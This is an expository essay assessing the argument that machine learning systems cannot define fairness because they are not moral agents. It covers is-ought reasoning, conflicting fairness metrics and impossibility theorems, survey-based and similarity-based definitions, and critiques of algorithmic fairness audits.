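# Can machine learning systems make moral judgements? The argument that non-moral agents cannot define fairness

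## The argument and the terms it uses

Employers, banks, hospitals and police forces rank and score people with machine learning systems, which are programs that developers fit to data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Once such a program helps decide who gets an interview or a loan, its developers need some account of what fair treatment is, and a few researchers have tried to get that account from machine learning itself. In *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023) argued that this cannot work because settling what counts as fair is a moral decision, and machine learning systems are in no position to make moral decisions. They never quite settle whether the systems lack the ability to make such decisions or the right to make them, and the difference matters a good deal.

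Suppose a firm has 500 applications and wants software to draw up a shortlist of 50. Management wants the shortlist to be both accurate and fair. The engineers ask what "fair" should mean. Should men and women reach the shortlist at the same rate, or should the software make mistakes about both equally often? They cannot agree. Someone then proposes letting the system work out what "fair" means and apply the answer, because it has processed far more text about people and work than anyone in the room has read.

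### How a system gets its objective

The meaning of that proposal depends on how a machine learning system acquires its behavior. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as "reject anyone without a degree". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a machine learning model instead learns a task from examples. Most leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

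To train a model for the shortlist, the firm might collect its past applications and mark each one 1 if it hired the person and 0 if it did not. The model takes in an application and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it returns 0.3 for someone the firm hired. If the engineers measure error as the squared difference, the error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, the model now returns 0.4, and the error drops to 0.36. After many thousands of such corrections, the model gives high scores to applicants who resemble the people the firm used to hire. The quantity that training reduces (or increases, if it is a reward) is the training objective. People choose it before training starts, and the procedure does not check whether they chose well.

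Engineers can build fairness into a model's training objective if they first express it as a number. A fairness metric is a formula that scores how fairly a system treats people or groups. Under the simplest one, a model is fair if it selects the same proportion of each group. If R = 1 means that the model selects an applicant, and A is the applicant's group, this condition is P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1) for every group a. For example, if 400 men and 100 women apply for 50 places on a shortlist, equal rates mean selecting 40 men and 10 women. Engineers can add the gap between the two rates, G, to the prediction error, E, and train the model to minimise E + λG, where λ sets how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap. The calculation does not determine the choice of G or λ.

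Automating more of the work does not obviously change this. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) examined software that automatically selects and tunes machine learning models. The user still supplies a dataset and a metric, and the software searches for the model that does best on that metric. They concluded that fairness cannot be automated, but their reasons do not concern moral agency. Each metric rests on its own factual and moral assumptions, and many metrics cannot be satisfied at the same time. Much of what makes an outcome fair also lies outside the part of the process that the software optimises. For example, a municipality can use machine learning to detect fraud in welfare applications or to find eligible people who have never applied, and it cannot use a metric from within either project to choose between them.

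The colleague at the meeting probably had a language model in mind. This is a machine learning system that developers train to predict text, and it can answer questions in words. The first, long stage of training, called pre-training, uses an immense number of examples from across the internet. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nobody would ask a résumé scorer what fairness is, because it returns only numbers, but a language model will answer with several articulate paragraphs. Other people's writing and preferences have shaped the weights that produce those paragraphs, and the dispute is largely about whether that disqualifies them.

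### Questions about fairness at three levels

Philosophers usually divide ethics into three branches, and the argument moves between them. Applied ethics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applied Ethics*, is the study of whether particular actions and practices are morally permissible, such as whether a firm may set aside ten places for women this year. Normative ethics is the search for the principles behind such judgements, including the fundamental principle of morality, if there is one. The view that a procedure is fair if it gives equally qualified people equal chances is a position in normative ethics, as is the view that fairness means making up for past disadvantage.

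Metaethics is the study of what people are doing when they call something "good" or "right", where moral values come from, and whether they hold for everyone (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Metaethics*). Two managers may disagree about quotas but agree that there is a correct answer. Two others may both favour quotas, though one may think this view is a moral truth and the other that it is only an attitude they share. *Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (2015) explains that normative ethics deals with questions within normative inquiry, while metaethics deals with questions about it, much as the philosophy of science deals with questions about science.

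The line between applied ethics and metaethics is not sharp. If someone concludes that the mass production of chickens is wrong because it violates the chickens' rights, a critic will eventually ask why anyone should believe that rights exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that question moves the discussion from applied ethics into metaethics.

### Educating algorithms

The passage that makes the argument interesting takes up only a few sentences of the 2023 paper. Most of the paper proposes that developers should *educate* algorithms rather than merely train them. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito compare algorithms to children, who absorb whatever surrounds them. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, did the same in a way, repeating users' abuse within a day of receiving it. Because children learn this way, parents and schools choose their books, explain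 the rules, correct bad behaviour, and keep some accurate but harmful material out of reach. In the paper, training means improving performance at one task, such as riding a bicycle, while education is broader and includes social values.

Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito distinguish unrepresentative data from what they call the hard problem. Engineers can fix a dataset that contains too few women by collecting more data, and the two set that problem aside as circumstantial. The hard problem remains even when the data are perfectly representative. If a society is unfair, representative data will include its unfair patterns, and a system trained to reproduce the patterns in the data will learn them.

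Amazon's recruiting tool is a well-known case. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team in Edinburgh had built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed". Engineers made the programs neutral to the terms they had found, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito cite the episode as one in which correction proved impossible, which is a bit stronger than what Dastin's sources described. Those sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified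 people, with results close to random, and that executives had lost hope for the project. The case is good evidence that a model will reproduce the pattern in its data, but weaker evidence that nobody could have removed that pattern.

Algorithm education has three pillars, one for each point at which developers can intervene. *Ethical data* means examples that people have selected, corrected or created to help the system learn ethical values. *Ethical programming* means code and rules that compensate for injustices. *Ethical revision* means correcting the system's outputs and giving it binding feedback, perhaps from a human mentor who acts as a role model. All three depend on someone who can recognise what is currently unethical and knows what to change. The authors therefore ask who is in a position to define what is ethical, and whether machine learning could do it.

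The argument takes as its example a 2021 framework by Izzidien and colleagues for measuring the fairness of acts with machine learning. The critics find the whole approach deeply worrying because it hands moral decisions to "morally agnostic entities", and they ask how an algorithm could define fairness when it has no authority to decide ethical questions. They then extend the argument to meta-ethics: "if AI cannot do ethics, it most likely cannot do meta-ethics, either." They add that philosophers would call this a vicious regress, an endless series in which each step depends on the next and nothing ever gets settled.

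### The argument in six steps

Laid out in order, with the missing premises filled in, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. To define what is fair is to make a moral decision.
2. Only a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does, can make moral decisions.
3. Machine learning systems are not moral agents.
4. So machine learning systems cannot define fairness.
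5. What cannot do ethics cannot do metaethics.
6. So machine learning systems cannot settle the higher question either: what claims about fairness mean, and whether any of them are true.

Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito do not present the argument in this form. They never state step 2, but they need something like it to get from "morally agnostic entities" to step 4. They also qualify step 5 with "most likely", which the numbered version omits.

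Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4, but the second half of the argument is less rigorous. Step 6 requires the claim that machine learning systems cannot do ethics, which follows from steps 2 and 3 only if "doing ethics" means making moral decisions. It can also mean studying them. A student who finds a contradiction in a theory of justice has done some ethics, as universities teach it, without deciding how to treat anyone.

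The paper lists "What is justice?" among its examples of metaethical questions, though many philosophers would place it in normative ethics, since rival theories of justice are rival accounts of what people owe each other. The sentence about metaethics also begins with "in short", as if it restated the question about defining fairness. Perhaps, then, the paper treats defining fairness as part of metaethics, and deciding particular cases as the ethics that machines cannot do. On that reading, steps 4 and 6 are the same. Keeping them apart follows the more usual division and allows somebody to accept step 4 while rejecting step 5.

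### "Not entitled" and "cannot (yet)"

The authors write that algorithms "are not entitled" to make ethical decisions, and a few lines later that algorithms "cannot (yet)" determine what is fair. The first claim is about authority and the second is about ability. A retired judge with no position at a firm might give an excellent account of fair hiring and still have no say over the firm's policy, while the new head of personnel has that say but may be a poor judge of what is fair.

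The word "can" in step 2 could refer to ability or entitlement. If it means ability, then step 2 means that only a moral agent is able to reach a moral decision, and evidence about how machines respond to moral questions could count for or against it. If it means entitlement, then step 2 means that only a moral agent may settle such matters for others, and a machine that gave excellent answers would be no closer to having that right. The rhetorical question starts from algorithms that are not entitled to decide and ends by doubting that they are able to define. This inference fails as it stands because lacking the right to settle a question does not make anyone worse at answering it, as the example of the judge shows.

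They may have meant either ability or entitlement. Some of what they write suggests ability, such as their remark that algorithms cannot understand what it is to be a social actor. Their complaint that owners, developers and users all hide behind the supposed neutrality of technology when a system does harm fits entitlement better, because it concerns who answers for a decision. The "yet" fits ability most naturally, and it makes step 3, or at least step 4, a claim about current technology that will need updating.

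Step 3 conflicts with other claims in the paper. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito adopt a definition of an artificial agent as a nonhuman entity that is autonomous, interacts with its environment and adapts itself in the process. A program that tells aeroplanes from birds would be one. They hold that if the program is also given the task of shooting at a target, as in a killing drone, it becomes an artificial *moral* agent, "a system with moral agency". Elsewhere they describe algorithms that already act as moral agents and are among the least educated on the planet. If the drone is a moral agent, step 3 is false of the drone, and the argument does not apply to it.

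The most likely way to repair the argument is to read the paper as using "moral agency" in two senses. In the thin sense, a system is a moral agent when its decisions have moral stakes, so the drone qualifies once it is armed. In the thick sense, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does, and nothing in the drone example suggests that a drone can do this. Step 3 needs the thick sense, but the paper defines only the thin one, and its authors say that the debate over machine moral agency goes beyond what they can cover.

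Their main thesis has the same tension. They want to educate algorithms "to decide ethically" and hope that systems will one day reinforce their own ethical conduct. If only moral agents can make moral decisions, and algorithms are not moral agents, that education looks futile. It makes sense if "deciding ethically" just means producing outputs that are acceptable by people's standards. People would then define what is fair, and the system would apply the definition. This is probably the most coherent position one can draw from the paper.

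### From "is" to "ought"

Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito make a second argument that does not depend on agency. They argue that a system moves from a description to a prescription when it uses data about whom a company hired in the past to decide whom to hire next. They call this the naturalist fallacy, or the is-ought problem, and credit David Hume with identifying it.

Hume's point about "is" and "ought" and the term "naturalistic fallacy" have separate origins. In his *Treatise*, Hume remarked that writers on morality pass without notice from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought", a step he found "altogether inconceivable". *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the term "naturalistic fallacy" comes from G. E. Moore in 1903. People now use it for the step Hume criticised as well. Scholars disagree about what Hume meant. The Stanford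 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* says that, on the dominant twentieth-century reading, no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters take him to mean that people first discover virtue and vice through feelings of approval and disapproval, and that someone who already has moral concepts may then draw moral conclusions from facts. If they are right, Hume's point would count against moral judgement by machines more because machines lack feelings than because their logic is bad.

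Critics of machine learning rely on the logical version. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate it with this argument: few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical. The conclusion doesn't follow, because it contains a moral term and the premise doesn't. An engineer might make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values they observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

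More data of the same kind will not help. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) discusses the comparisons that developers collect to train language models on human feedback. A person who prefers answer A to answer B may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, conforming to what others think, or misreading the question, but the recorded click is the same in every case. Spizzirri considers the objection that developers need not derive values from data, because they can assume that people have a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and use the data to estimate it. He replies that this only moves the gap between data and values, because the assumption is itself a moral commitment presented as a modelling choice. He is right that it moves the gap, but developers can defend an openly stated moral premise by moral argument, as they would have to defend any other.

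Strictly speaking, the hiring model infers no "ought", because its score is only a description, meaning roughly "this person resembles those you hired before". The "ought" enters when the firm acts on the score, and the firm supplies the missing premise that it should go on hiring the same sort of people. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito half acknowledge this. They first describe the error as a developers' illusion, the belief that patterns in the data show what is desirable, and only afterwards ask what else an algorithm does if not commit this error. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) makes the same distinction in defence of its own system, Delphi, which learns moral verdicts from data about what people believe. The paper separates the finding "people think abandoning babies is bad" from the prescription "abandoning babies is bad", and describes its aims as primarily the former.

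So the charge counts against deriving a standard of fairness from past decisions, but it does not show that a machine could not reason from a moral premise once it had one. Hume's gap is between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be, and it applies equally to a human personnel officer who copies last year's shortlist. Steps 2 and 3 therefore need other support.

### Ethicists at every stage

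The charge does support the first of the three pillars. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It learned good manners because those pedestrians had them, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. Developers who choose which street the system learns from on ethical grounds avoid the fallacy, because the norm then rests on their own principles and the observations only supply the details. They must then state and justify those principles. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes the same point by asking from whom the system should learn, whose behaviour the data should leave out, and who decides.

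Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito argue that ethics experts should work on the data, the programming and the revision. They want moral philosophy to be a core part of AI developers' degrees, and AI development to become a branch of applied ethics. They also want companies to train the staff who design these systems, and regulators to enforce standards for the data, programming and revision. These recommendations depend on the claim that algorithms cannot yet determine what is fair, so they are only as strong as the argument for that claim.

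The argument also relies rather heavily on experts. The two authors admit that educated people make unethical decisions all the time, and they conclude that education may be necessary but not sufficient for good moral decisions. Kim and colleagues, discussing an earlier attempt to train a system on the intuitions of professional ethicists, note that such experts notoriously disagree and that their intuitions do not differ markedly from other people's. Weerts and colleagues instead direct practitioners to the stakeholders whom a system will affect. At the firm, an ethicist could certainly tell the managers what each fairness metric assumes, and could probably spare them some bad arguments, which is a reason to invite one to the meeting. But skill at moral philosophy is not enough to establish that the ethicist should choose the metric.

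## What it means to define fairness

According to step 1 of the argument, to define what is fair is to make a moral decision. This sounds too obvious to need a defence, partly because "define" covers several activities, some of which involve less morality than others. Dictionary editors, for example, define "fair" without deciding how a firm should treat its job applicants.

Four people at the firm with 500 applications could each truthfully say that they had worked on the definition of fairness. An analyst *applied* a definition that somebody else supplied by checking whether last month's shortlist satisfied the equal-rates formula. A colleague showed the staff imaginary shortlists, asked which ones they found fair, and *inferred* a definition by looking for the formula that best fit their answers, which is roughly what dictionary editors do. A manager weighed equal selection rates against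 equal error rates and *chose* between them. The director *laid down* the result by signing it into company policy, so recruiters now have to follow it whether or not they agree.

Step 1 could be true of some of these acts and false of others. If it is false of what a given system does, the argument fails for that system, whether or not the system is a moral agent.

### The golden-rule system

Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito attack a system described in *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021). The system is meant to read a sentence about what one person does to another and label the act fair or unfair. Izzidien and Stillwell begin by defining an act as fair if one would accept having it done to oneself, which is a version of the golden rule.

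Izzidien and Stillwell then defend the rule against its critics. George Bernard Shaw joked that we should not treat others as we would like to be treated, since their tastes may differ. Izzidien and Stillwell answer that everyone wants others to consider their tastes, so the rule already requires it. A criminal might also use the rule to argue for release, since the judge would want to go free in his place. They answer that the judge must also consider everyone else, and that other people do not want criminals released.

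The software is used only after fairness has been defined. It uses ALBERT, a small language model trained to guess hidden words in a large body of English text. Given "London is the (blank) of Britain", it supplies "capital". To test the sentence "the man murdered the security officer", Izzidien and Stillwell rewrite it with the man as the victim: "a man would (blank) like to be murdered". ALBERT fills the blank with "not". The man would not accept being murdered, so by the definition his act was unfair.

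ALBERT supplied one premise here, that people do not like being murdered, and it did so only because English sentences of this shape tend to contain "not". The two researchers supplied the premise that turns this into a verdict about fairness. If they had defined a fair act as one that the man's employer would approve of, they could have written a template for that, and ALBERT would have filled in the blank too. So they determined what fairness is and gave their reasons in print, and the machine applied their definition. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito instead present the system as a case of asking a machine to determine what fairness is.

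The method sometimes needed human help. "The police arrested the hacker" becomes "a hacker would (blank) wish to be arrested", and ALBERT fills the blank with "never". By the same reasoning as before, the arrest was unfair, and so is nearly every other arrest, because hardly anyone wants to be arrested. Izzidien and Stillwell noticed the problem and changed the template by hand to "a hacker is (blank) happy being hacked". ALBERT again filled the blank with "never", with a score of 0.44.

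The new sentence tests whether hacking is unfair and is no longer about the arrest. To apply its answer to the arrest, someone must already know that the arrest was a response to the hacking and that a wrong can justify a penalty. The answer "never" also counts in favour of the arrest now, whereas in the first template it counted against it. Whoever made the repair therefore supplied much of what the system was supposed to find out. Izzidien and Stillwell offer a few illustrative sentences and no accuracy test, so it is unclear how often their templates would need this kind of help. The example does suggest that applying a principle stated in ordinary words can take moral judgement whenever a case does not fit the words, though here a human made that judgement.

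In *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness* (2021), the same two researchers also tried to avoid defining fairness themselves. They reviewed psychology experiments, many of them "dictator games", in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another who cannot retaliate. They concluded that a sense of responsibility best explains giving, and that benefit and harm, emotion, and reward and punishment contribute less. For each factor they wrote a pair of opposed sentences, such as "it was very responsible" and "it was very irresponsible", and turned them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together. A new sentence counts as fair if its vector is closer to the favourable sentences than to the unfavourable ones. The method scored 81.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases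 and false alarms, and 86.2 with a further machine learning step.

This is inference from what people do, but most of the inferring happened before any machine was involved. Izzidien and Stillwell selected the studies, assumed that whatever makes people share money also makes an act fair, and wrote the sentences. One pair of sentences contrasts being free and rewarded with going to prison and being punished, so a sentence about a deserved prison term would presumably shift towards "unfair", much as the arrest did.

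### Two groups of applicants

Most research on fairness in machine learning uses counts rather than sentences, where the choice between definitions is harder to overlook. Suppose the firm has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are suited to the job. The software makes mistakes, but it seems fair to both groups. In each group, 80% of the people it selects are suited, and it selects 80% of the people who are suited.

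| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suited and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuited but selected | 10 | 4 |
| Total selected | 50 | 20 |
| Share of those selected who are suited | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suited applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuited applicants selected | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% |

The last four rows correspond to well-known fairness metrics. *Predictive parity* requires that selected applicants be equally likely to be suited in both groups, and the software passes. *Error rate balance*, also known as equalised odds, requires that suited applicants be rejected equally often in both groups (the false negative rate) and that unsuited applicants be selected equally often (the false positive rate). The software meets the first condition but fails the second, since an unsuited applicant in group A is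 four times as likely to get an interview as one in group B. The software also fails the equal-rates condition, usually called *demographic parity*, because it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that ties these numbers together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

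Here p is the share of a group who are suited (its base rate), PPV is the share of those selected who are suited, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula follows from counting. Multiplying p by (1 − FNR) gives the proportion of the group who are both suited and selected. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the proportion who are selected but unsuited, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of unsuited people who are selected, which is the FPR. For group A the result is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same for both groups because the software has the same PPV and FNR for each, so the false positive rates have to differ whenever the base rates do.

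The firm could repair any one of the failures, but each repair would make something else worse. To bring group B's false positive rate up to 20%, it would select 16 unsuited applicants from B instead of 4. Then only half of those selected from B would be suited, and a recruiter who knew this would have a reason to trust them less. To equalise selection rates while keeping 70 places in all, the firm would take 35 people from each group. Group B has only 20 suited people, so even if the software identified every suited applicant without error, at least 15 of B's places would go to unsuited people and at least 15 suited people in group A would be left out.

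Chouldechova was writing about criminal courts. COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data for 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differ so much, an imperfect tool that meets Northpointe's measure of fairness has to fail ProPublica's.

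*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in group A with a score of 0.7 are suited, and likewise in group B. The average score of suited people should be the same in both groups, and the average score of unsuited people should also be the same in both groups.

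The same applicants can illustrate the core of the proof. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of suited people in the group. For example, a hundred people who score 0.7 add 70 to the total, and 70 of them are suited. Let x be the average score of the unsuited and y the average score of the suited. The other two conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Group A then gives 50x + 50y = 50, and group B gives 80x + 20y = 20. These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the software makes no mistakes, scoring every unsuited applicant 0 and every suited applicant 1.

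If both groups had contained 50 suited people, the two equations would have been identical, and imperfect scores could have met all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three can be met only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Approximate fairness does not help much either, because a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

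### What the impossibility results prove

The theorem holds however the scores are produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers. A panel of wise and experienced recruiters would face the same conflict as the software, so the theorem does not support the idea that machines are worse placed than people to say what is fair. It does show that neither people nor machines can choose between the conflicting definitions of fairness by mathematics alone, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to choose.

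The theorem also does not show that fairness is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports Green and Hu's objection that treating a conflict between statistical measures as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory". It also describes the philosopher Brian Hedden's argument that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical measures that fairness requires. If he is right, unequal error rates do not by themselves make calibrated software unfair. The theorem poses a dilemma only for someone who already thinks that fairness requires all of the conflicting conditions, which is a moral view.

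In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) interpret each fairness metric as a moral view about what people deserve. Enforcing demographic parity treats the groups as equally deserving of the outcome on average, whether or not their members are suited to it. Equalised odds makes that assumption only when comparing suited people with each other, or unsuited people with each other. The two metrics conflict whenever the groups' base rates differ and the predictions carry any information about who is suited.

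The table doesn't show which assumption is right, because that depends largely on how the 50 and the 20 came about. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that learns to predict the appraisal scores of current employees. If managers have been marking down people from group B, then "20 suited" partly reflects the managers' bias. If the scores are accurate but members of group B had fewer chances to acquire the skills, the number is correct but may still result from injustice. The data look the same either way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives a medical example. A program meant to find patients with high needs used the cost of their past care as a stand-in for need, and fewer black patients received support as a result. The program's developers had decided what "need" would mean before anyone chose a fairness metric.

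The right metric also depends on what happens to the people selected. In the hiring example, a false positive benefits the unsuited applicant. In a bail hearing, it may mean jail for someone who would have committed no crime, though the same error would be much less objectionable if a high-risk rating led to an offer of help. For lending, Weerts and colleagues assume that a loan harms a borrower who will default on it. On that assumption, a bank that equalises approval rates by lending to more people who cannot repay may hurt members of the group it meant to protect. They invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

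### Asking people which metric is fair

One way to avoid the choice would be to leave it to the public and treat the result as a finding. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause tried something like this in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019). They recruited 100 crowd workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about skin cancer. Each test showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and actual outcomes, alongside the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why. Each participant took up to 20 of these tests.

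A program estimated which metric each participant seemed to be following. The researchers gave it four candidates: demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates, and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that turn out to be wrong). Each started with a probability of one quarter. If a participant picked the algorithm that looked more unequal by one metric, the probability of that metric rose, and the program then chose the next test to separate the remaining candidates as quickly as possible. In simulations, tests in random order would have taken at least 600 questions to separate them. A probability above 80% counted as a match.

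Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4%, and the rest of the participants matched none of the four metrics. The researchers had expected the best match to be equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine.

The finding is less certain than those percentages make it seem. Demographic parity is the only one of the four definitions that participants can check without looking at what really happened to anyone, so people who wanted to save effort would look like its supporters. To test for this, Srivastava and colleagues ran a much smaller trial with a second interface that calculated and displayed the disparities. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. They describe this as a majority in both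 scenarios, but 9 of 20 is not a majority. The samples are too small to settle the question, though the drop for cancer is what one would expect if some of the original result came from saving effort. The participants were also younger and more liberal than the American population, and had nothing at stake.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that because algorithms affect people's lives, the most appropriate notion of fairness is the one that matches people's own. That is a respectable democratic principle, but it is a moral premise that they assumed before the survey, and even a perfect survey would not have supplied it.

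The premise is also open to challenge in the case they studied. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, considers what would happen if a court enforced demographic parity between men and women when predicting reoffending. If men reoffend more often, women could stay in prison longer despite being the lower risk. Chouldechova also sets demographic parity aside because it is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Two specialists therefore consider demographic parity badly suited to criminal justice, yet it was the metric that fitted four-fifths of participants in the crime scenario. Another survey would not show whether the participants were careless or saw something the specialists missed.

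### Treating similar people similarly

Another hope is that a deeper, undisputed principle will determine which definition is right. The usual candidate is that like cases should be treated alike. Its mathematical form, individual fairness, requires that D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for any two people x and y, where d measures how different the two people are and D measures how different their chances of each outcome are under the system M.

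Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, illustrates individual fairness with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the similarity measure ignores wealth, so the distance between them is about 0.01. If the system gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7, their treatment differs by 0.2, far more than 0.01, so the system counts as unfair. That seems right, but it depends on the decision to ignore family wealth, which Fleisher points out was a moral decision.

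Two of his cases illustrate this dependence. One university trains its software on past admissions that favoured white applicants. The software accurately picks successful students, partly because racism on campus holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Both systems use race, and for each one someone could construct a measure of similarity by which it treats similar people similarly. Most people will think the second university's practice is better, even if they have doubts about affirmative action. But they cannot derive that moral judgement from the principle, because they need the judgement to build the measure.

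The principle is also too weak. A system that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but the able applicants it turns away still have grounds to complain. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition of fairness.

Some researchers want to learn d from human judges by asking them which applicants are alike. This again infers a definition, and Fleisher thinks it promising up to a point. Averaging over many judges will remove most of their random errors but preserve any prejudice they share. Fleisher allows that a learned measure could usefully collect moral judgements people have already made and flag the cases that violate them. Used this way, the measure applies people's views about fairness rather than defining fairness.

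The principle that like cases should be treated alike therefore settles very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it, since people can be alike in their risk score or alike in what they went on to do. The two sides share the general idea of fairness but have different conceptions of it, meaning particular accounts of what fairness demands.

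Binns suggests that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for various egalitarian considerations, or ideas about how people should be equal. Egalitarians disagree about whether to equalise welfare, resources, or what people are able to do. They also disagree about why discrimination is wrong, and whether a program discriminates can depend on the answer. If discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's contempt or hostility, then a program with no mental states cannot discriminate, though the people who built it might. If it is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, then every such program discriminates by design, since it gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded attributes.

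Binns doubts the second account because an employer who stops rejecting smokers and instead gives everyone a test is still generalising, this time from test scores to job performance. Answering this objection requires philosophical argument. Binns says people must make such hard choices between metrics before the technical work of detecting unfairness can begin.

### Whether an algorithm can be fair

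All of this assumes that an algorithm can be fair or unfair. Narayanan (2025) doubts this in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* A false positive rate is a property of an algorithm, but whether people are treated fairly depends on the organisation that uses it and what that organisation does with the results. He mentions research on Kentucky, where the introduction of risk scores benefited white defendants more than black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions in response to the scores more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this difference in how judges responded.

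Narayanan's simpler example is hiring software. Journalists who tested a video-interview tool called Retorio found that it gave the same candidate a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background. If the bookshelf helps men and women equally, the tool would pass an audit for sex bias despite being worthless as a guide to anyone's ability. Narayanan adds that employers tend to use such tools to fill retail and call-centre jobs, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them, so the indignity falls mostly on people with low incomes. No metric applied to one system at a time will measure this disparity.

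He and his co-authors have argued elsewhere that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics. On that view, a gap between two groups is like a high temperature, which is a reason to look for an illness but is not the illness itself. So an engineer who picks a metric has not defined fairness. This mostly makes the engineer's moral decision bigger, because the firm now has to ask whether it should screen people by video at all.

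Narayanan also questions the assumption that people define fairness first and apply it second. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract, but find out what they care about by choosing between particular policies. The firm's managers may not know how much accuracy they would give up for equal selection rates until they see the two shortlists side by side. If so, people define fairness partly while applying it. Machine learning does not suit this way of working well, because somebody has to state the objective before training starts.

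Narayanan thinks that in some cases the right to define fairness belongs to democratic politics, not to scholars. In 2016, Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, based on what the company said were cost and efficiency. A black resident's chance of living in a chosen neighbourhood was less than half that of a white resident. How much of a country's history a retailer must make up for is, in his view, a political question that even a brilliant argument for one fairness criterion will not settle.

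### Where step 1 holds

Step 1 is false when the task is to apply a fully specified definition. Once the managers have adopted equal selection rates and said which groups to compare, a spreadsheet can check last month's shortlist by division, without making any moral decision. Step 1 is more plausible when the definition is a principle in ordinary language, such as the golden rule. Someone had to see that arrests were a case to handle differently under the rule, not a counterexample to it, and that required understanding what punishment is for.

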